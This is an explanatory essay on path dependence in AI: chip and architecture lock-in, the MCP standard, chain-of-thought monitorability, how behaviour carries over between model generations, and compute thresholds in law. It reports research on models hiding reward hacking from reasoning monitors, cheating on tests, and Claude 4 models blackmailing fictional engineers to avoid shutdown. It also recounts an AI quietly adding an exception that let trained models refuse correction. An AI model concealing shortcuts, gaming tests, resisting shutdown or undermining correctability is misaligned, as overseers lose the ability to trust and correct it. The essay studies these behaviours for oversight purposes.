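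Alternatives to the transformer have had mixed success. A standard transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, a step called attention, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Mamba, a design from 2023, instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. Its inventors wrote it specifically to run fast on graphics processors, so even this alternative had to fit the existing chips. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which used standard attention in only a quarter of its layers. The same year, the Chinese company MiniMax returned to standard attention for its M2 model after trying a similar mixture, partly because the software for the alternative was less mature.

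The effects of a decision about how to arrange a model's layers can therefore fade within one or two model generations. The broader commitment to networks built from large batches of multiplications has lasted since about 2012, and all of these alternatives share it. Nobody knows how much better or worse AI would be without it, for the same reason that nobody knows how good steam cars would have become.

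### What it costs to switch chips

Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming graphics processors, in 2007, and researchers have been writing code for it ever since. Anyone who switches to another company's chips has to replace or retest some of that code. They are in a similar position to typists who had learned QWERTY, except that a few very large customers buy a big share of AI chips.

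Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on computing, and a rival chip would do the same work for 20% less. If adapting the software costs $200 million, the developer would save $400 million a year and recover the cost of switching in six months. A university group that spends $200,000 a year would save $40,000 a year. Even if its switch cost only $100,000, recovering that would take two and a half years, and by then the group might have a different project and students.

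Large developers have used several kinds of chip. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The high cost of switching chips is more likely to hold back small research groups, so the hardware lottery may matter most for unusual ideas that no one with a large budget has taken up yet. That cost will fall if AI systems can do more of the work of adapting code.

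### The Model Context Protocol

AI models also need ways to use other software, such as calendars, databases and code editors. Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool, so ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

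Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024, and it became a shared standard in about a year. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, adopted it in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft announced support over the next two months. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

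Some of the protocol's details lasted only months. A revision in March 2025 let programs bundle several requests into one message, and the next revision, in June, removed the feature. The March revision also added a standard way for a tool to check who was using it, which the first version lacked. Changes like these are fairly easy because an application and a tool agree on a version when they connect.

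MCP meets two of the conditions for a lasting standard, since thousands of independent developers build tools for it and those tools have to be compatible with the applications. It meets the other two less fully, because a few companies make the most popular AI applications and could agree to switch together, and a connector is often a short program that someone can rewrite in a day. MCP should therefore be easier to replace than the 32-bit internet address.

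MCP's more important effect may be on how easily customers can change models. MCP tools come with descriptions in ordinary text that any capable model can read, so a company can switch to another developer's model without rebuilding its connectors. If every AI company had kept a private interface, switching would have cost more. But customers and tool makers wanted a common interface, so someone else would probably have provided one within a few years if Anthropic hadn't.

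### How training affects written reasoning

Rewarding or penalising what a model writes while it reasons could affect how well people can oversee AI for as long as they rely on reading that text. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports earlier evidence that a model needs them on sufficiently difficult tasks.

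Developers can have a second model read a model's reasoning and look for signs of misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using coding tasks where OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes took shortcuts. A model might, for instance, alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model.

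Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can backfire. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and that honest attempts pass 60% of the time while shortcuts pass 90%. The developer then subtracts 0.5 from the score whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

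| Attempt | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, a shortcut scores the same whether or not the model mentions it, so training doesn't favour concealment. The penalty makes an unmentioned shortcut the highest-scoring option. Honest work may still become more common at first, because training can only reinforce what the model already tries, and the model may rarely take a shortcut without mentioning it. But each time it does, the high score makes it more likely to do so again. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites Baker and colleagues for the finding that training against a reader of the reasoning can encourage concealment.

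Rewarding good reasoning carries a similar risk. If a grader gives higher scores to reasoning that sounds careful, the model may learn to write careful-sounding text that has little to do with how it reaches its answer. The simplest precaution is to score only the result.

### Google's evidence on concealment

Google has measured what happens when training does act on the reasoning. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

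If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 would be silent and 89 mentioned. After a 26% rise, there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 mentioned, so silent shortcuts would have quadrupled. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. These totals are rough because the 26% rise is in signs of shortcuts, not confirmed cases.

In a similar run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence, although from only one small run, that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the model to stop mentioning cheating.

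Whether a grader can see a model's reasoning is a routine engineering detail. The effects of getting this wrong in a production run could last until the developer replaces the model, or longer if later models learn from its answers.

### A norm that every developer has to keep

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint position paper on preserving readable reasoning. It called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took a similar position in January 2026. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) said that development choices could easily cause companies to lose the ability to monitor reasoning,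 and recommended that companies publish standard tests of that ability.

If readability depends on developers' restraint, little prevents them from abandoning it. QWERTY lasted because anyone who abandoned it alone was worse off. By contrast, a company that stops protecting readable reasoning loses no compatibility, may gain a cheaper or more capable model, and can make the change without outsiders noticing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed four indicators that developers should publish and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four.

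Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance per year of abandoning the norm, independently of one another. The chance that all five keep it is 59% after one year and 7% after five. In reality, their decisions probably aren't independent, because a company that gains customers by dropping the norm gives its rivals a reason to follow.

A dispute over OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026 showed how the norm might weaken. According to Hashim, an anonymous source told *The Information* that Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of layers once for each word it writes. A looped one repeats some of those layers several times, so it can do more work before writing each word. This gets more performance out of a smaller model, and it runs on the same chips, so the hardware lottery gives developers no reason to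 avoid it.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the position paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one step, so by that measure Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Hashim reports that some critics objected to even a small step in this direction because they wanted a norm against companies sacrificing readability for performance.

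Outsiders have had trouble checking either side's view. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) identifies only one open-source family, Ouro, that reasons well and lets researchers vary the number of loops. Law may eventually serve some of the norm's purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the European Union's code of practice has developers report to the EU's AI Office on how readable their models' reasoning is.

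### Whether better models become unreadable anyway

Some recent evidence suggests that readability would decline even if every developer kept the norm. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written steps and how well they can control what they write. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without written steps.

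Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. Lowering this number is the whole purpose of pretraining, so a developer can't avoid the effect without accepting a worse model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link and called on all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

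The UK AI Security Institute found a large recent jump in how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. Two more jumps of that size would bring the limit to about 30 hours, enough for a great deal of professional work, but one jump is a poor basis for a forecast, especially if it came partly from a change of architecture that developers can make only once.

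*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes from the institute's tests that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute had forecast the general direction in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), which drew on interviews with 25 experts. The forecast assumed no effective intervention, so developers' choices could still matter.

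OpenAI's study doesn't imply this either. Besides perplexity, it found that architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text had an influence. Developers have more freedom over these three, and the last two can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains.

Models' control over their written reasoning hasn't risen steadily with capability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more post-training. That is hard to reconcile with its finding in November that reinforcement learning can improve this control. Cheng noted in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet. 凤凰网 adds that recent models still struggle to leave out a specified subject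 when their reasoning is tens of thousands of words long, and that the institute only tested models that were explicitly told to do so.

Developers may also be able to restore some lost readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' reasoning more informative to a monitor, whether or not their readability had declined. It is still unclear whether the gains survive further training. The method also conflicts with the simple rule of leaving reasoning alone, because it rewards a model for what it writes there. Rewarding reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's behaviour is different from penalising alarming words, but a company that allows the first will find it harder to promise that it never does anything like the second.

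If the text becomes uninformative, developers might read a model's internal states instead. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint, comparing models that reason in text with models that reason in strings of numbers. Success depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. The tests covered mathematics and question answering, which are far simpler than the long tasks companies now give AI agents. Customers and regulators who see only the text also could not use a method that needs access to the model's internals.

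The two explanations of declining readability are partly compatible. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, much of that reasoning has to appear in the text. Once it can solve the problem without writing, the reasoning stays in the text only because of habits the model acquired in training. As models improve, readability therefore becomes less secure, and it matters more that developers don't train those habits away.

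The norm could matter even if it only delays the loss of readable reasoning. Suppose reasoning stays readable for four years if developers keep the norm and for two years if they don't. At the 5% yearly rate of lock-in assumed earlier, lock-in has about a 9% chance of happening in the two extra years, when people could still read the reasoning of the systems involved. Developers could also use those years to find and fix faults in their models' behaviour. Hashim notes that OpenAI has already caught misconduct by reading reasoning while training a new model.

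## How a model's behaviour carries over to its successors

Companies replace their models every few months, so a habit of one model, such as refusing to discuss a certain subject, lasts only if each new model picks it up. Suppose a company replaces its main model twice a year and a habit has the same chance of surviving each replacement. The last column of the table uses the 5% yearly rate of lock-in assumed earlier.

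| Chance of surviving each replacement | Chance of lasting five years | Chance of reaching lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 71% |

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes four channels that could carry behaviour from one model to the next: training data, company procedures, the habits of users and developers, and public expectations. A behaviour may need only one of these channels to carry over. One that nearly always carries over from each model to the next is far more likely to last across many models than one that usually does.

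### Training data written by earlier models

Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, known as synthetic data. They often give a model problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning from its successful attempts, and add that reasoning to the next model's training data. They select this text because it led to correct answers, but it may also contain traces of the older model's attitudes, which the new model could pick up.

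In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It generally did not appear when teacher and student came from different underlying models.

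One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated outputs, so an instruction to love cats also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training the student to prefer those numbers then makes "cat" more likely too. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect doesn't need such links, which counts against this explanation. The effect depends on the few places where teacher and student would have chosen different digits, and it largely disappears if the student doesn't train on those digits.

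Subliminal learning may be too fragile to carry much from one generation to the next. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models. LoRA retrains a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The addition's size depends on its rank. For a 4,000-by-4,000 block of 16 million weights, a rank of 8 gives only 64,000 adjustable numbers, and a higher rank gives more. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the team retrained all the weights.

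The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Alibaba's Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. In another run, Nief and colleagues trained the student with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's own prompt.

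A developer building a new flagship model usually trains all its weights and writes a new system prompt, and often starts from a new underlying model. Any of these changes should weaken the effect. The results from OpenAI's models are harder to dismiss, because Cloud's team retrained them through OpenAI's service and the company doesn't disclose the service's training method.

### Reasoning that outlasts the filter

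Habits can also carry over through text that is clearly related to them, even after a developer removes every instance of the bad behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, or getting a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. One problem was to write a program that finds the smallest of three numbers, but one test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass that test only by treating those numbers as a special case.

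The system prompt instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. The team used a second model and their own reading to filter out solutions that cheated, which left 146 honest examples. They removed the instruction to cheat from these examples and trained the same model on them. After this training on honest solutions, the model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

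The reasoning in the examples probably caused this. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. In some, it considered a workaround and then wrote the correct program anyway. Because the training left out the instruction that had prompted these thoughts, the model learned to have them without it. When Azarbal and colleagues left the instruction in, training on honest solutions reduced cheating.

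They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But each model cheated more than one trained with the instruction left in. Unlike subliminal learning, then, this kind of transfer can occur between different underlying models, though it doesn't always make the behaviour more common.

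The team tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They didn't test training on the answers alone. If the reasoning causes the effect, a developer could weaken the effect by deleting or rewriting that reasoning, though it is often what makes the data useful.

### Text about how AIs behave

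Models also learn from what people write about AI, including research papers, news reports and science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text affects behaviour by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The first learned from ordinary web text and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the team added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

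The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intend. For instance, a misaligned model might secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered only some of these scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

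| Training data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs improved a model's behaviour much more than training on documents about badly behaved AIs worsened it, and the improvement extended to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. Some of the difference remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to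 recognise.

The experiment also suggests that a developer doesn't have to retrain a model from the beginning to change the tendencies it picked up from the internet. Models trained on documents about good behaviour throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of training, using about a tenth as many, the figure was 15.2%. Adding the documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

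These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily. Forethought speculates that text about a named model, such as Claude or Grok, could influence that model's successors more than text about AI in general, but adds that post-training might remove much of this influence.

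### Company procedures

A company can pass a behaviour on by training each model towards the same specification. Rewriting that specification takes time, because lawyers, safety researchers, product staff and executives all have to agree again. Engineers may have built their training methods around its approach, so a company that relies on rules would have trouble switching to a specification that describes a character. The existing specification has also guided billions of conversations, so staff know where it goes wrong. Forethought adds that the people who wrote it may be proud of it.

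Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on Claude's character and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it, so changing a principle there could mean changes in many other places. Anthropic also credits several Claude models among the document's contributors. Earlier models have therefore had some influence on the text that shapes later ones, separate from any influence through training data.

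A company can change its procedures quickly when it finds a fault that everyone wants to fix. After tests in which Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, Anthropic substantially revised its safety training in time for Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months later. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision. Nobody had to be persuaded that blackmail was wrong, so the company changed its methods but kept its aim. Change would probably take longer if staff disagreed about the aim, such as how readily a model should talk about politics.

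A company can weaken this source of carry-over by writing an alternative specification in advance, building training data and tests for it, and trying it on a small internal model. A later change of policy then doesn't have to wait for months of engineering. Models can also vary under a single specification. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training.

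### What users and developers get used to

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, from the list of models that users could choose. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and later that month it made GPT-5 warmer. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

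The complaints kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. They may have had a longer effect on its successors, because OpenAI said the feedback had influenced the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o's style will last, because many people like a warm model, and competition might have led OpenAI to make its later models warm even if GPT-4o had never existed.

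The 0.1% figure probably understates how attached people were to GPT-4o, since only subscribers could still choose it. If the figure refers to all users, and one in twenty paid, then about 2% of subscribers used the old model on a given day. That is still a small minority, and OpenAI was willing to disappoint those users.

People also need time to come to rely on a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, then began withdrawing it three days later. Hardly anyone could have come to rely on the flattery in that time.

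Software developers may find it harder than individual users to adapt when a model's behaviour changes. Suppose a company sells a homework helper for children and relies on a model to refuse requests for sexual content. If the next model refuses fewer of them, the company has to build its own filter or find another supplier. Thousands of companies may make similar assumptions without writing them down. Forethought compares these assumptions to the numbered codes that web servers use to report errors. The designers of those codes gave little thought to the distant future, and the codes are now very hard to change.

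An AI company can weaken this channel by running the old and new models side by side for a while, or by letting customers set the behaviour themselves. It also affects only the ways people already use AI. People have not yet formed habits around AI agents that bargain with strangers on their owners' behalf, for example, so a developer has much more freedom in deciding how those agents behave.

### What the public expects

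Companies may also keep a behaviour because the public would object to losing it. Suppose people have come to expect that the main AI models won't favour the government of the day or the companies that made them. If a government then demands a model that praises it, voters can easily see the change and may object. Without that expectation, they might not notice. Forethought thinks public pressure will mostly protect behaviour that people consider good, although close scrutiny could make any change to a specification controversial.

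MacAskill and Davidson argue that several sets of expectations about AI could each be stable. People might come to expect AI models to have ethical commitments and be horrified when one helps with something cruel. Or they might see AI as a tool that should do anything legal its user asks, and think a model that objected was broken. Companies would build whatever people expected, and the resulting models would confirm the expectation. The public might similarly come to either condemn retraining that removes a model's ethical limits or accept it as normal.

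A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a small early difference could grow. Suppose 55% of people expect AI to use ethical judgement and 45% expect it to be a tool. Companies build what the majority expects, and each year a fifth of the remaining minority adopts the majority view after using the models on sale. After five years, 85% expect ethical judgement. A few popular products in the first year could be enough to reverse the starting shares, in which case only 15% would expect it after five years.

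This model assumes that everyone uses the same kind of AI. If companies sell both kinds, or let customers choose, the two expectations could coexist indefinitely. MacAskill and Davidson argue that opinion is malleable, citing past changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition. The same examples show that even a widespread expectation can collapse. An early product may well influence what people expect of AI, but one notorious accident could change those expectations.

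Expectations also do little to constrain a company where the public can't see what its model does. A company that drops impartiality in a model built for a single ministry may not face the complaints it would soon get for doing the same in its public chatbot.

### New situations and new models

A behaviour can carry over from one situation to another, as when a model that has learned to be honest in conversation is also honest when it manages a firm's accounts. It can also carry over from one model to its successors, as when a new model is honest because its predecessor was. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model might follow a rule in only one kind of conversation, and every successor might do the same because the company keeps reusing the training data.

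Kutasov and colleagues studied transfer between situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. They then compared several kinds of training data, measuring the amount of data in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads.

| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct afterwards |
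|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. This data still worked as well as 28 times as much data about situations like the test, and it also led to better behaviour in a broader audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in Sonnet 4.5's training.

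Getting trained behaviour to carry over well from one situation to another still seems hard. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, and its work includes understanding failures like these.

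The history of Anthropic's training data is more informative about transfer between generations. The company used the scenarios resembling the test for only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it has applied its broader methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Staff chose to drop the scenarios within a generation and keep the broader methods through several, so the new models didn't have to inherit anything from the old ones' outputs.

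This is evidence against strong carry-over through training data, at least for behaviour that a company can see and wants to change. Three million tokens is a tiny amount next to the 500 billion in the main training stage of even the small models that Tice and colleagues built. Forethought accepts that narrow, easily noticed behaviours shouldn't be hard to replace, but it expects general attitudes to be harder, along with goals that a model has to pursue consistently across many tasks.

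Poor transfer between situations could help an old habit survive. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's misconduct arose largely because its safety training consisted mostly of conversations. When the model had to act on its own with software tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about untrustworthy AIs. A company might similarly replace a habit in every situation it trains and tests, but the next model would keep it in others. If more and more pretraining text comes from earlier models or describes them, their influence would be strongest in the situations the company missed.

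### Inheriting a specification in a hurry

A specification could have its greatest effect if AI progress became too fast for people to revise it. Forethought imagines a period of two or three months in which AI systems do the research needed to build their own successors, and the intelligence of the best model doubles every week. Nine to thirteen doublings would multiply it by roughly 500 to 8,000, though such a measure may not be meaningful. The people in charge would face urgent decisions every day. Training each new model towards the previous model's specification would seem cautious, and they might do it without noticing that they had made a choice.

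A rule that suits a modest model could end up governing a much more capable one. Suppose a specification tells the model to follow a business customer's instructions without asking for reasons, unless they are obviously harmful. The rule saves time in a chatbot that answers questions about train tickets. If it carries over to a system that runs most of a country's research laboratories, it gives enormous power to whoever writes the instructions, which the people who approved it for the chatbot would have had no need to consider.

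Such capable AI could also help rewrite the specification, and AI already does some related work. In the advice data that Kutasov and colleagues used, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and leaving out that step raised the rate of misconduct from about 1% to 19%. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic sees early signs that AI could soon automate this part of training, but it didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

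Forethought doubts this reply for two reasons. AI may stay better at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a model more capable, than at deciding how a model ought to behave. And if people suspect the AI has aims of its own, letting it rewrite the rules for its successor would give it an ideal opportunity for sabotage.

A small incident illustrates the second doubt. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes how the researcher asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept correction from people, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The trained model then never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it saw, and the researcher discovered the exception only after asking Claude why the experiment had failed. This is one user's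 account, and Claude may have just copied a familiar idea. But the exception ended up in the training documents even though the researcher was running tests, and a team in a hurry might not have run any.

AI help also speeds up some parts of changing a rule more than others. It can quickly produce training data for a new rule, but executives, lawyers and governments still have to agree on what the rule should be. If they have agreed on an alternative beforehand, AI could put it into effect within days. Otherwise, the old text may be the only one that everyone has accepted, and keeping it could be wiser than adopting a rushed replacement.

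The scenario may never happen, and researchers disagree about how likely such rapid progress is. Suppose it has a 10% chance of happening and, if it does, a 50% chance that the people in charge keep the old specification throughout. A sentence in that specification then has a 5% chance of becoming a rule for the final system, even if the company would otherwise have deleted it the following year. The system might still not follow the rule, as Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match its constitution.

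## Laws, reporting thresholds and company rules

An old specification may survive because it is the only text everyone at a company has accepted, and laws often last for the same reason. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argued that increasing returns, which economists had studied mainly in technology, are at least as common in politics and often harder to escape.

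### Why rules outlast their reasons

Once a rule is in force, companies buy software and train staff to comply with it, and officials learn to read the reports. This spending affects later choices because it keeps the old rule cheap to follow, while a new rule would require new spending. For this reason, Pierson objects to the common practice of calling it a sunk cost, a term economists use for past spending that should not affect current choices.

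Suppose two reporting systems would each cost a company $3 million to build, but one costs $1 million a year to run and the other $600,000. The second is better if neither has been built. But a company that has already built the first would have to spend another $3 million to save $400,000 a year, and would need seven and a half years to recover the money. A politician who faces re-election in two years would get complaints about the switch, while a successor would get the credit. Pierson cites President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, who declined to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem".

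A rule also creates groups that want to keep it. Auditors sell the reports it requires, and large companies that already comply may be glad that smaller rivals must comply too. Pierson adds that people who gain authority from one rule can use that authority to change other rules in their favour. He also cites Theda Skocpol's research to show that organised groups can last a long time. She studied 58 American associations that had each enrolled more than 1% of the population at some point, or 0.5% for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still that large a century or more later. Her sample includes only groups that reached that size, so it overstates how long a typical group lasts.

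A law is harder to replace than a product, because anyone who wants to change it has to assemble a majority. Lawmakers often make laws difficult to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. Even critics of a law may prefer to leave it alone, because reopening one clause may prompt others to reopen the clauses they dislike.

Pierson explains why rules might last, but he doesn't measure how long they do. The study of close votes suggested that inattention, rather than investment, keeps rules in place. A scandal or a deadline may be enough to change an AI rule that lasts because nobody is thinking about it, but people may struggle to change one that companies and officials have invested in, even after they notice the problem. Pierson also accepts that governments can sometimes switch everyone at once, as when Britain adopted metric units, but he thinks this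 works mainly when switching takes little money or effort.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (calculations such as additions and multiplications). No model was then publicly known to have used that many, and the threshold was meant for future models. About six weeks later, negotiators in the European Union agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ for the AI Act, which was low enough to cover GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

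President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remained in use. California legislators had already used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and they used it again in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

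The earliest choices probably mattered most, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. In 2023, legislators had very few AI precedents to draw on, so each new one had a large influence.

The two thresholds trigger different duties, and different people can change them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What crossing it does | Creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk" | Makes the model a "frontier model" and its maker a "frontier developer" |
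| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish safety information with each new frontier model, report critical incidents |
| Extra duties | None based on revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | The state legislature |

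The European threshold is only a presumption. A company can argue that its model is safe even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below it for other reasons, such as its number of users. California's threshold is part of a definition, so officials have no such discretion.

Californian legislators considered faster ways to update the threshold. According to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power and instead asked the state's Department of Technology for a yearly report with recommendations. That amendment could matter for longer than the threshold, because it determines who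 has to act each time the threshold becomes outdated.

### Capable models below the threshold

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining. In the same post, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used under 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning, so the low figure isn't due to leaving out that later stage of training.

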